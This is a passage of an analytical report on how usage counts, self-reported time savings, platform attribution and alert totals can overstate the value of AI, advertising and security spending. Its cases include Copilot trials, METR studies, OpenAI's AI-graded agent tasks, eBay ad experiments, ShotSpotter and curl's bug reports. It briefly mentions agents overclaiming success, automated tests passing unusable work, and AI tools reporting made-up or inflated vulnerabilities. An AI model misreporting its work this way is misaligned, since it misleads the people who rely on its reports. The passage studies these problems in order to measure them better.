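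Even when a dashboard's dollar values are not useful evidence, its count of actions can provide another check on claimed time savings. At the Department for Business and Trade, the dashboard recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If those users saved 26 minutes a day, each action saved about 23 minutes. A meeting summary or a first draft might save that much, but a typical email would not.

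The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by also surveying staff without licences, so it did not have to rely on users to imagine their work without Copilot. However, it gave the licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues rather than assigning them at random, and nobody measured how long tasks took before the trial. The estimated saving was 10 to 12 minutes until the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, which raised it to 19. The department's explanation is that people who are keen on AI spend longer on such tasks anyway, which had hidden part of the saving. This may be right, but an estimate that changes so much when analysts adjust for one variable might well change again if they adjusted for another.

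It is also unclear what the 19 minutes refer to. The department estimated daily savings for each of the eight tasks, from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching. These estimates average about 19 minutes and add up to 155, so the headline figure seems to be an average per task, not a daily total. A total of 155 minutes a day would be hard to believe when only 30 percent of users said they saved more than an hour. The 19-minute and 26-minute figures therefore do not measure the same thing, and the smaller one does not show that the larger was exaggerated by seven minutes.

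The Department for Business and Trade ran the smallest trial, with 1,000 licences and 300 usable diaries, but unlike the others, it asked users to record for each task whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they had done the task only because they had Copilot. If the output went unused or the task was new, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and changed generating images from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5 hours.

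The adjustment for new tasks is especially relevant to a reporting loop, because a system can create work that nobody would otherwise have done, and a formula based on usage will count that work as time saved. But the department's approach can undervalue AI use, because it gives no credit for worthwhile new tasks, such as summarising a report that the user would never have had time to read.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised reports better and faster, taking about 13 minutes compared with 42 for the others. They were slower at data analysis (25 minutes against 21) and less accurate, although users who kept diaries had reported large time savings on the same kind of work. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

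The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences noticed no improvement. Productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so this is more a gap in the evidence than a finding that Copilot failed. Some users spent the saved time on strategic work, and others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk.

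The largest and least rigorous of the three figures was repeated most widely. UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), a ministerial statement, called the cross-government methodology "robust". Microsoft acknowledged that the savings were self-reported, but concluded that "AI can deliver measurable ROI [return on investment], fast". It also equated the savings to a full year's work by 1,130 civil servants, a total apparently calculated as if all 20,000 licence holders had saved as much as the 7,115 who replied.

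Nine of the 12 organisations kept their licences, and the government expanded to 31,000. No published evidence shows that the 26-minute figure influenced these decisions, though the pattern resembles a reporting loop. Departments may have renewed because their staff liked Copilot, which can be a good reason to pay for it. Of the respondents, 82 percent said they would not want to go back to working without it.

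### When developers will not work without AI

A randomised trial had already shown that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) restates the finding that, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers themselves thought AI had made them faster, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research*, so a survey like the British one would have recorded a saving.

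The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the 19 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

METR had run into one such difficulty when it tried to repeat the trial. From August 2025 it recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI (the interval runs from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). Among the new ones they took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers both figures unreliable, chiefly because the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI were missing:

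- Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which cannot have helped.
- Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.
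- Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The tasks done without AI served as a small holdout, which is work excluded from the spending so that researchers can measure the spending's effect. Years of spending on AI can make a holdout harder to arrange, because people reorganise their work around the tool. A hospital would therefore do better to measure the effect of its monitoring system while its analysts still know how to work without it.

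Refusing to work without a tool is also ambiguous evidence of its value. One developer compared working without the tool to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The developer may have been right that it takes much longer, or may mostly have been describing the extra effort. The British civil servants who did not want to give up Copilot could also have meant that it saved them time or that it saved them effort.

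### Who graded OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how much the company's own agents contribute to its research. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The main figures also appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

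In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had explained how the company graded such tasks. An AI system, which OpenAI called an "agentic classifier", judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI used only tasks for which it could find a ground truth outcome. The November estimates continue the same line of work, so an AI system probably graded those too.

An AI grader can check far more sessions than people can, and it can avoid being misled by an agent's overclaiming if it looks at what happened to the code instead of the agent's summary. But automated checks have misled researchers before. In an early test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR (2025) found that 38 percent of the model's attempts at real software tasks passed the automated tests, yet none of the attempts that people reviewed was ready to use without changes.

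Leaving out unclear cases could also inflate the reported success rate. If a grader finds 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear cases, the reported rate is 50 percent. If all the unclear cases were failures, the true rate would be 40 percent. Agents may well leave more unclear results when they fail, since finished code is easier to recognise than abandoned code.

The rise since March is more trustworthy than the level, because a grader with a constant bias would distort both months in a similar way. But part of a rise can come from a change in the tasks. If researchers gave agents only monitoring and serving code, in equal amounts, at the success rates OpenAI reported, the overall rate would be 52 percent. If monitoring grew to 60 percent of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 57 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report noted that researchers were using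 agents for more monitoring, and researchers presumably also learn which tasks are worth handing over. Such a gain is real for the company, but it would not justify expecting the same success on work that people still do themselves.

Success rates also do not measure how much time the agents saved. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures are stricter and count only tasks that agents finished unaided. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool, and asked language models to estimate how long the contributors' work would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8 percent of the contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch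 AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The new tasks in the British diaries raise the same problem.

OpenAI has some evidence that does not depend on a grader. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of its main technical support channels, and a team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because attendance fell. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power by then.

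By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. Few other companies could let their bills grow this much, and OpenAI supplies the product itself.

### The bill as a separate signal

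Several companies that buy AI changed course in 2026 when they looked at what it cost. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, writes that managers had encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. An employee at one business spent more than $150,000 on tokens in a month. The companies most committed to AI spent an average of about $7,500 per employee per month.

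Then a senior Uber executive said that the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the expense, and soon afterwards Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards.

A token leaderboard has the same defect as assisted hours, because both treat more use as a better result. The AI bill rises with use too, but a finance department treats it as a cost. The bill also reaches people who had no part in running the AI programme, which gives a company some of the benefit of an independent assessment. At these companies, the bill seems to have interrupted the feedback loop, which the usage figures had only reinforced.

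But a bill doesn't measure benefits. Uber's cap applies equally to an engineer whose agents do a week's work overnight and to one whose agents make no progress, and it could stop spending that was well worth the money. In the budget model, a cap prevents runaway growth, but the company still doesn't learn its true need. Uber would have to compare the work its employees produce above and below the limit to learn whether $1,500 is too little or too much. A dashboard like Microsoft's would be little help because it values each search at $7.20, so about ten searches every working day would appear to justify the whole $1,500.

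## Advertising trials that switch the spending off

Online advertisers can make the kind of comparison Uber would need by withholding adverts from some regions or people and measuring how much less they buy. Online advertising also closely resembles a reporting loop. An automated system places a shop's adverts, reports the sales it credits to them, and recommends a larger budget, which the shop pays to the company that runs the system. Because each sale has a price, a trial can measure the adverts' effect in dollars.

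### How the platform asks for more

Google sells advertising space by auction, and its AI can bid for the advertiser. Google's *About Smart Bidding* explains that the AI predicts how likely each person is to "convert", usually by buying something, and sets a bid for every auction accordingly. More than 80 percent of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, according to the company's undated page *Setting Smarter Search Bids*.

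If a campaign could do better with more money, Google may label it "Limited by budget" and suggest a higher budget. Google's *Fix “Limited by budget” status* lists the factors behind the suggestion as recent performance, the current budget, the keywords and the targeting settings. It does not list the shop's profit margin or the sales the shop would make without adverts.

Google recommends budgets for campaigns that repeatedly use up their daily budget and could get more clicks and views. Google's *Tips for optimizing your average daily budget*, which explains this, also suggests automated bidding to advertisers who want to be sure of using their whole budget. So a shop that lets the AI spend its whole budget is more likely to get a recommendation to spend more.

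The requests can be large. Search Engine Journal describes an account where Google suggested raising the budget from $75 a day to $690, and notes that accepting recommendations raises an account's "optimization score". In July 2026, Google moved a report on missed clicks, sales and sales value into its main recommendations page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Moved Missed Opportunities From Labs To Recommendations Tab* (2026) quotes Google, which says the report shows the performance "you could've achieved in the last year" with different bids and budgets. In *Google Ads Puts a Price on Campaigns Constrained by Bids and Budgets*, the marketing agency TechWyse points out that an advertiser will find "You missed €50,000" harder to dismiss than "Raise your budget", and that Google has not published its method.

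The advertiser still decides whether to spend more. Google lets customers apply many recommendations automatically, but Google's *About applying recommendations automatically* states that this will not increase their budgets. A recommendation to spend more may also be right, since a shop that caps a profitable campaign misses out on profit. However, it is hard to know whether a campaign is profitable.

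### Sales that would have happened anyway

Attribution means crediting sales to the adverts that buyers saw or clicked. For example, if someone watches ten seconds of a video advert and buys from the shop's website within three days, Google counts the advert as having led to the sale, even if the buyer had already decided to buy the week before.

Automated bidding can make this problem worse because it targets people who are likely to buy. In one of Google's examples, a clothing shop's bids change for people who put a product in their shopping cart last week. Many of those people would have come back without an advert.

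Suppose a shop spends $5,000 advertising to each of two groups of 10,000 people. Each sale brings in $100, of which $40 is profit before the cost of advertising, and the platform credits its adverts with every sale to someone who saw one.

| | People with something in their cart | People new to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy without adverts | 500 | 20 |
| Buy with adverts | 550 | 170 |
| Credited revenue per dollar of advertising | $11.00 | $3.40 |
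| Additional revenue per dollar of advertising | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Profit or loss from the adverts | −$3,000 | +$1,000 |

The platform's report would make the first campaign look more than three times as good as the second, although the first loses money and the second is profitable. A manager who trusted the report would move the budget to the first group, and so would a bidding system that optimized for credited sales.

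According to PPC News Feed's *Google Ads Launches Results Tab for Recommendations* (2026), a new tab shows advertisers how a campaign performed after they accepted Google's advice to change bids or budget, compared with an estimate of how it would have performed without the change. This is the right comparison, but Google supplies the estimate. Even a perfect estimate could mislead if the tab measures performance by credited sales. For example, doubling the first campaign to reach another 10,000 people with full carts would add 550 credited sales, but the ads would cause only 50 of them.

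### The allegation about Meta's Shops ads

Advertisers also depend on the platform to calculate revenue correctly. PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads* describes a 2025 complaint by Samujjal Purkayastha, a former product manager at Meta, alleging that the company had overstated the return on its Shops ads, which sold products within Facebook and Instagram. The complaint alleges that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as sales revenue, which inflated the reported return by 17 to 19 percent, and that it subsidised the ads' bids by up to 100 percent. It also alleges that the Shops team would have missed its main internal target without the inflation, which would mean the figure misled Meta's managers as well as advertisers.

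Meta told Mumbrella, for *'A crack in the wall'*, that the allegations about its advertising practices "are without merit" and that it had "full confidence in our performance review processes". In *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025), the London Central Employment Tribunal dismissed a request for interim relief, a temporary remedy while the case continues, without deciding whether the allegation was true. Meta admitted an older error in 2016, when it said it had overstated average viewing times for video adverts, by up to 80 percent according to AppleInsider's *Meta accused of inflating ad results dodging Apple privacy rules*.

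An overstatement of 17 to 19 percent would matter to a shop with thin margins, but attribution can cause much larger errors. In the example above, the first campaign's credited revenue was eleven times its additional revenue. An accountant could find the shipping fees by checking the platform's figures against the shop's receipts, but couldn't tell from the receipts which customers would have bought anyway.

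### What happened when eBay stopped paying

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, answered that question for eBay by switching off its search adverts. They first tested searches that included the company's name, such as "eBay shoes". In March 2012, eBay stopped paying for adverts on these searches on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine, but kept paying on Google for comparison. About 99.5 percent of the lost clicks came back through the free search results. People who typed "eBay" were already looking for the site, so eBay had been paying for visits, most of which it would have received anyway.

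Searches such as "used guitar" are a harder case, because without an advert the searcher might have gone to another shop. eBay switched off its Google adverts for these searches in roughly 30 percent of US regional media markets and compared sales there with sales in similar markets where the adverts continued.

A simple statistical analysis of spending and sales had estimated the return at more than 4,100 percent, and the estimate was still above 1,600 percent after controlling for differences between regions and dates. The trial's estimate was −63 percent, meaning that eBay got back about 37 cents for every dollar it spent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −124 to −3 percent. The adverts may have had no effect, which would be a return of −100 percent, or may have nearly paid for themselves, but the trial ruled out anything like 1,600 percent. The researchers calculated the two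 high figures themselves rather than taking them from Google's reports. However, both figures count sales to customers who already intended to buy as effects of the adverts.

The adverts increased purchases by new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers whose purchases did not change. A company that saw only the average effect might stop advertising altogether, when it would do better to advertise to fewer people.

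eBay is unusually well known, and other companies may depend more on adverts for their own names. Coviello, Gneezy and Goette ran a similar trial with Edmunds.com, a car-shopping website, and found that it lost more than half of the traffic from such adverts when it switched them off. Traffic is not profit, but Edmunds would clearly have been wrong to copy eBay's decision without a trial of its own.

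### Why a million customers may be too few

A trial can also be too small to measure the return precisely. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 advertising trials by large American retailers and financial firms, most of which reached millions of people. The median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company might know only that its return was between −40 and 60 percent.

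The returns to advertising are hard to measure because people's spending varies far more than an advert changes it. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. Customers spend an average of $7 each during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. If half of each sale is profit, the adverts must raise average spending by 35 cents to earn a 25 percent return.

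The formula for the size of the trial is:

*t* = √(*N* / 2) × (effect / standard deviation)

*N* is the number of people in each group, and *t* measures the size of the effect relative to chance variation. Lewis and Rao treat a trial with an expected *t* of 3 as reliable, because such a trial would detect the effect about nine times in ten. With a million people in each group, *t* is √500,000 × (0.35 / 75), or 3.3. With 100,000 in each group, *t* is 1.04, and the trial would usually fail to detect the effect of a profitable campaign.

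Even the larger trial only shows that the adverts had some effect. The adverts must raise spending by 28 cents per person to break even and by 35 cents to return 25 percent, so telling these outcomes apart means detecting a difference of 7 cents. Because 7 cents is a fifth of 35 cents, detecting it takes 25 times as many people. For an expected *t* of 3, the trial would need about 41 million people, and the adverts for half of them would cost about $2.9 million, slightly more than the $2.8 million cost of all 25 trials together. Only three of the 25 could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from break-even.

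A trial can also go out of date. In August 2026, Google changed how its AI bids for many campaigns that are limited by budget, and *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* advised caution with Google's forecasts for the rest of the month. According to TechWyse, the change affects campaigns that had been doing better than their targets. Suppose a shop had set a target of $50 per sale but was paying only $35. If the AI now spends $50 per sale, a $3,500 budget will buy 70 sales instead of 100, and a trial from the spring will overstate what the budget buys in the autumn.

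### Whether more data can replace a trial

Since trials are so demanding, an advertiser might prefer to compare people who saw an advert with similar people who did not. Lewis and Rao show why this is risky. If an advert costs half a cent per person and each additional sale earns $30, it breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that modest targeting could produce a difference between viewers and non-viewers 600 times as large as that effect. Their figure assumes that the targeted people are ten percentage points more likely to buy, which is more than modest. But even if one person in 100 would normally buy and targeting finds people who are only a tenth more likely to, the difference from targeting is still six times the break-even effect.

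Facebook has much more data about its users than most advertisers do, but it has not been enough to reproduce the results of randomised trials without using the randomisation. In *Close Enough?* (2023), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tried to do this for 663 Facebook trials, using more than 5,000 facts about each user and two modern statistical methods. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase from adverts was 5 percent in the trials, 24 percent by the better method and 64 percent by the other. In an earlier comparison using 15 Facebook trials, Gordon and colleagues also found that such methods often failed to match the trial results.

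Comparisons made without a trial can also understate the effect of advertising. Lewis and Reiley ran a trial with 1.6 million customers of a large retailer and found that adverts on Yahoo raised purchases by about 5 percent, enough to make the adverts profitable. Simply comparing people who had and had not seen the adverts would have suggested that the adverts reduced sales. Physical shops accounted for 93 percent of the increase, and people who never clicked accounted for 78 percent, so a report of online sales after a click would have missed nearly all of it. To get a precise estimate, the researchers had to supplement the random assignment with data on customers' browsing, so the result does not rest on random assignment alone.

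Evidence from television is also mixed. AdExchanger's *How often does advertising really pay off* describes a study of 288 brands in which at least 11.2 percent had a clearly positive long-term return on advertising. The study was not a randomised trial, and for many of the brands it is unclear whether the advertising pays.

### From sales to security alerts

As in advertising, an AI agent that chooses cases likely to succeed will get credit for successes that would have happened without it. This is true even when nobody can put a price on the agent's work. If a customer-service agent takes the easiest questions, many of those customers might have found the answer on the website. In the invented hospital's second quarter, the monitoring system flagged 34 events that needed action. If the hospital's ordinary antivirus software would have caught 25 of them, the expansion should get credit for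 at most nine.

Measuring the benefit in dollars is much harder for the hospital than for a shop, because a shop can add up its receipts, while the hospital has to estimate what prevented intrusions would have cost. The most important outcomes are also rare. Suppose a serious intrusion hits one hospital in ten each year, and the monitoring would halve that rate. For an expected *t* of 3, a trial would need about 500 hospitals with the monitoring and 500 without it for a year. The hospitals without it would risk serious intrusions, which do far more harm than a few lost sales.

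The hospital could run a smaller holdout by extending the monitoring to a random half of the 2,000 devices it does not yet cover, then having its analysts search both halves by hand at the end of the quarter for unnoticed problems. But at about four confirmed events per thousand devices, the halves would often differ by three events by chance alone. The vendor could run a large enough trial across all its customers, as advertising platforms do, but the hospital would then depend on the vendor to report the result.

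## Case records from threat detection and threat intelligence

A trial large enough to measure what security monitoring prevents would leave hundreds of hospitals without it, so most of the evidence about security spending comes from case records. These include counts of alerts, the outcomes of investigated alerts, and threat intelligence, which is information organisations collect about attackers and attacks to guide their defences. Some of the records describe inflated threats and others real ones, but very few show why anyone approved a budget.

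### From an alert to a budget

In a security loop, the report to management typically gives the total number of alerts from sensors and AI models, often alongside a vendor's threat intelligence about attacks elsewhere. If the board then pays for more sensors, the added sensors examine more events and the next total is higher.

That total is a poor guide to the threat, because harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the invented hospital's system examines a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 100 of them belong to attacks, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the system is also 99 percent accurate, meaning that it flags 99 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 malicious events and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 in every 100 alerts will be false.

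| Situation | Real alerts | False alerts | Total | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million events, 100 malicious | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 | 1.0% |
| Attacks double | 198 | 9,998 | 10,196 | 1.9% |
| Monitoring doubles, and the new million events include 20 malicious ones | 119 | 19,999 | 20,118 | 0.6% |
| As in the first row, but the system flags only 0.1% of harmless events | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 9.0% |

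If attacks double, the total rises by 1 percent, too little to notice on a chart. If the hospital doubles its monitoring, the total doubles, even though the new devices face few attacks. The share of alerts that turn out to be real is more informative, because it rises when attacks become more common and falls when monitoring spreads to devices that are attacked less often. In the hospital's two quarterly reports, this share fell from 10 percent to 9 percent.

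A detector can still be useful when only a low share of its alerts are real. Checking 10,098 alerts to find 99 of the day's 100 malicious events is much easier than searching a million events for them. But at five minutes per alert, the checking would take about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for 105 analysts. No hospital would hire that many, so the vendor can offer a second AI system to sort the alerts. If the second system is also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first system's, about half of the remaining alerts will be real. If the same harmless events fool both systems, the hospital will have paid for a second system that removes none of the false alerts.

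### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Chicago is a rare case in which an official outside the police department compared alerts with outcomes. The city used ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors with an algorithm that flags sounds resembling gunfire. An employee of the vendor listened to each recording and decided whether to send an alert, and the city then dispatched officers, who reported what they found. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 17 months from January 2020:

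| | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| City dispatched police | 50,176 | 100% |
| City recorded an outcome | 41,830 | 83.4% |
| Police found evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Number matched at least one report of a police stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Police recovered a gun in a matching stop | 152 | 0.3% |

The inspector general concluded that responses to the alerts rarely produced evidence of a gun-related crime. The 9.1 percent figure may be slightly too low because it counts alerts with no recorded outcome as failures; excluding them raises it to 10.9 percent. The last two rows omit stops that officers filed under a different number and guns they found without stopping anyone.

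The vendor, now called SoundThinking, replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. It claimed 97 percent accuracy, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Questions Raised About Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection*. The vendor is right that an alert can be correct even if officers find nothing, because the shooter may leave with the gun before they arrive. The 9.1 percent is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the share of alerts that were gunfire. But if every alert counts as evidence for itself, no alert can ever be found false. The city's records could not show how many alerts were gunfire, and finding out would have required checking a random sample of alerts by other means.

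Chicago's gunfire detector could have been accurate and still been of little use to the city. If 97 percent of its alerts were for real gunfire, then police found evidence of a gun crime after fewer than one in ten of those shootings.

Independent figures on gunfire are also hard to find. The inspector general cites research from Washington, DC, in which residents called 911 about only 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents. The researchers used ShotSpotter data to measure unreported gunfire, so any false alerts in that data would make residents look less likely to call than they were and exaggerate how much gunfire the police would miss without sensors.

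The monthly figures are more favorable to the system. Between May 2020 and May 2021, alerts rose by 25 percent, from 3,210 to 4,000, and the gun-related crimes that officers recorded after alerts rose by 27 percent, from 275 to 350. If a surge of fireworks or a looser threshold had caused the increase in alerts, recorded crimes should have risen more slowly than alerts. The alert count may have been a reasonable guide to the trend in gun crime but a bad guide to the amount.

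New sensors can create a misleading trend, though. In a St. Louis study that the inspector general also cites, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 percent after the city installed ShotSpotter, while 911 calls about shots fell by about 30 percent. A police chief who looked only at the number of responses would have thought that gunfire had risen sharply. The researchers found no significant reduction in crime that they could attribute to the sensors.

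Alert counts also changed how some Chicago officers behaved. The inspector general read 72 reports of stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert. In ten of them, officers cited how often alerts generally occurred in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. More searches in those areas could produce more arrests there, much as in the urn model of predictive policing.

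Chicago committed more money before this check existed. The city signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018 and became the vendor's largest customer. In November 2020 the police department asked for an extension, and in December the city extended the contract to August 2023. In March 2021 the department requested approval for an annual 5 percent increase in the price per square mile. The inspector general published the outcomes in August 2021. The contract records give dates but no reasons, so it is only a presumption that the number of alerts persuaded anyone to renew. The price depended on area, so extra alerts from the same sensors would not have raised the bill.

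Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against it, decided not to renew the contract. The inspector general's report had come out three years earlier, so the election probably mattered more than the report.

### The ransomware paper that MIT Sloan withdrew

Chicago could send officers to look, but a board that reads threat intelligence about attacks on other companies usually has no way to check it. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues attributed 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware attacks to AI-enabled groups in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the researchers worked at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two at Safe Security, which sells cyber-risk software.

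The calculation had three steps:

1. The researchers labelled eight ransomware groups as AI-enabled.
2. They added up all the attacks by those groups, which came to 2,272.
3. They divided this by a total of 2,811 recorded attacks.

The label applied to whole groups rather than individual attacks, so if a member of LockBit, the largest group, had once used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would have been counted. The evidence for some of the labels was also thin. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the footnote cites a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which was after the period the researchers were counting.

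The total also seems to leave out every ransomware group except the ten leading "AI-associated" ones. Another table in the paper lists those ten, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly the same number, 2,811. If so, the 80 percent figure is the share of the ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out, and the researchers had linked all ten to AI.

Security specialists objected strongly to the paper, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. They complained that it cited malware projects that had been inactive for years, and that it was unclear how the researchers had determined that AI was involved. One critic, Kevin Beaumont, thought it read more like marketing than science. The paper gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

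MIT Sloan removed the paper, gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title and promised a revision. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* also reports the defence that the work had not asserted a definitive global percentage. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". The withdrawal shows that this method could not measure how much ransomware groups used AI, not that they used it little.

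The paper also recommended AI-powered defences, including automated risk assessment, for which it cited Safe Security's own blog. Safe Security was therefore helping both to identify a problem and to recommend the kind of defence it sells. The figure spread. Five months after the paper's date, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote on a security news site that the statistic "isn't theoretical". But no published record links it to a purchase, so its effect on spending is presumed.

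### Bug reports at curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers usually estimate that thirty billion copies exist, according to *The pressure* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. In April 2019, curl began offering a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a genuine security flaw. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in payments. Then AI made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist.

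| Period | Number of reports | Share that curl's team confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | – | Above 15% |
| 2025 | More than double the rate of earlier years | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% |

Volunteers had to spend time reading every false report and working out why it was wrong. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the rewards would stop at the end of January, to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies". This is the only case here in which someone who controlled the rewards said that the reports had changed the decision, and the effect was to reduce spending.

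It is less clear whether the money had caused the flood. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports, so a bounty alone was not enough to cause one. Ending the rewards was a crude version of eBay's experiment. The reports kept coming, and by April they were arriving faster than ever and most were good. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now involved AI, and listed more than two dozen other projects whose developers had noticed the same trend. Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement, since the tools reached those projects too, but ending the bounty may have discouraged some of the worst submissions.

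The team was receiving twice as many reports per month as in 2025 and confirming more than three times the share of them, so it was finding at least six times as many real vulnerabilities. By November 2026 it had confirmed 81 that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. In October, Stenberg brought a release forward by a few weeks because one of its 22 fixes was for a rather significant flaw.

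Good reports also need attention, and here they increased the work people put in. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that he was working more than ever. The team then refused all vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg had announced in advance. After January, curl had a queue of reports but no longer had a reporting loop in the narrow sense, because the team's extra work did not pay for the reporters' AI tools.

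The team's verdicts also let readers compare an AI system's claims with an expert's judgement. In May, an analysis with Anthropic's Mythos model reported five vulnerabilities, and the team confirmed one, of low severity, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 by email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

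Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but the reported number of vulnerabilities was nine times too high. A manager who saw only the email would have thought there was a security emergency, and one who saw only the 11 percent confirmation rate would have undervalued the scan. That rate was somewhat lower because the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg notes that somebody else probably would have found these flaws if Anthropic had not, so the scanner should not get credit for all of them.

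### When the threat really is growing

The rise in discovered flaws extends well beyond curl. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave that figure in a speech described in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

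Many of these weaknesses were presumably there all along, since Horne described them as ones that organisations had tolerated for too long. A count that rises because of better searching can still reflect a real increase in need, because attackers can use the same AI tools as defenders. A flaw that was almost impossible to find in 2024 becomes more dangerous once anyone can find it easily, even if the code hasn't changed. This differs from the extra cases of Legionnaires' disease that Danish doctors found by testing more people, because testing other people doesn't make a patient sicker.

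For some months, the evidence of danger was mainly software flaws rather than attacks. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. He described the evidence in much the same way on November 3. On November 24, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC's statement may reflect incidents that took weeks to investigate, or a rise that was real but still smaller than the rise in discovered flaws.

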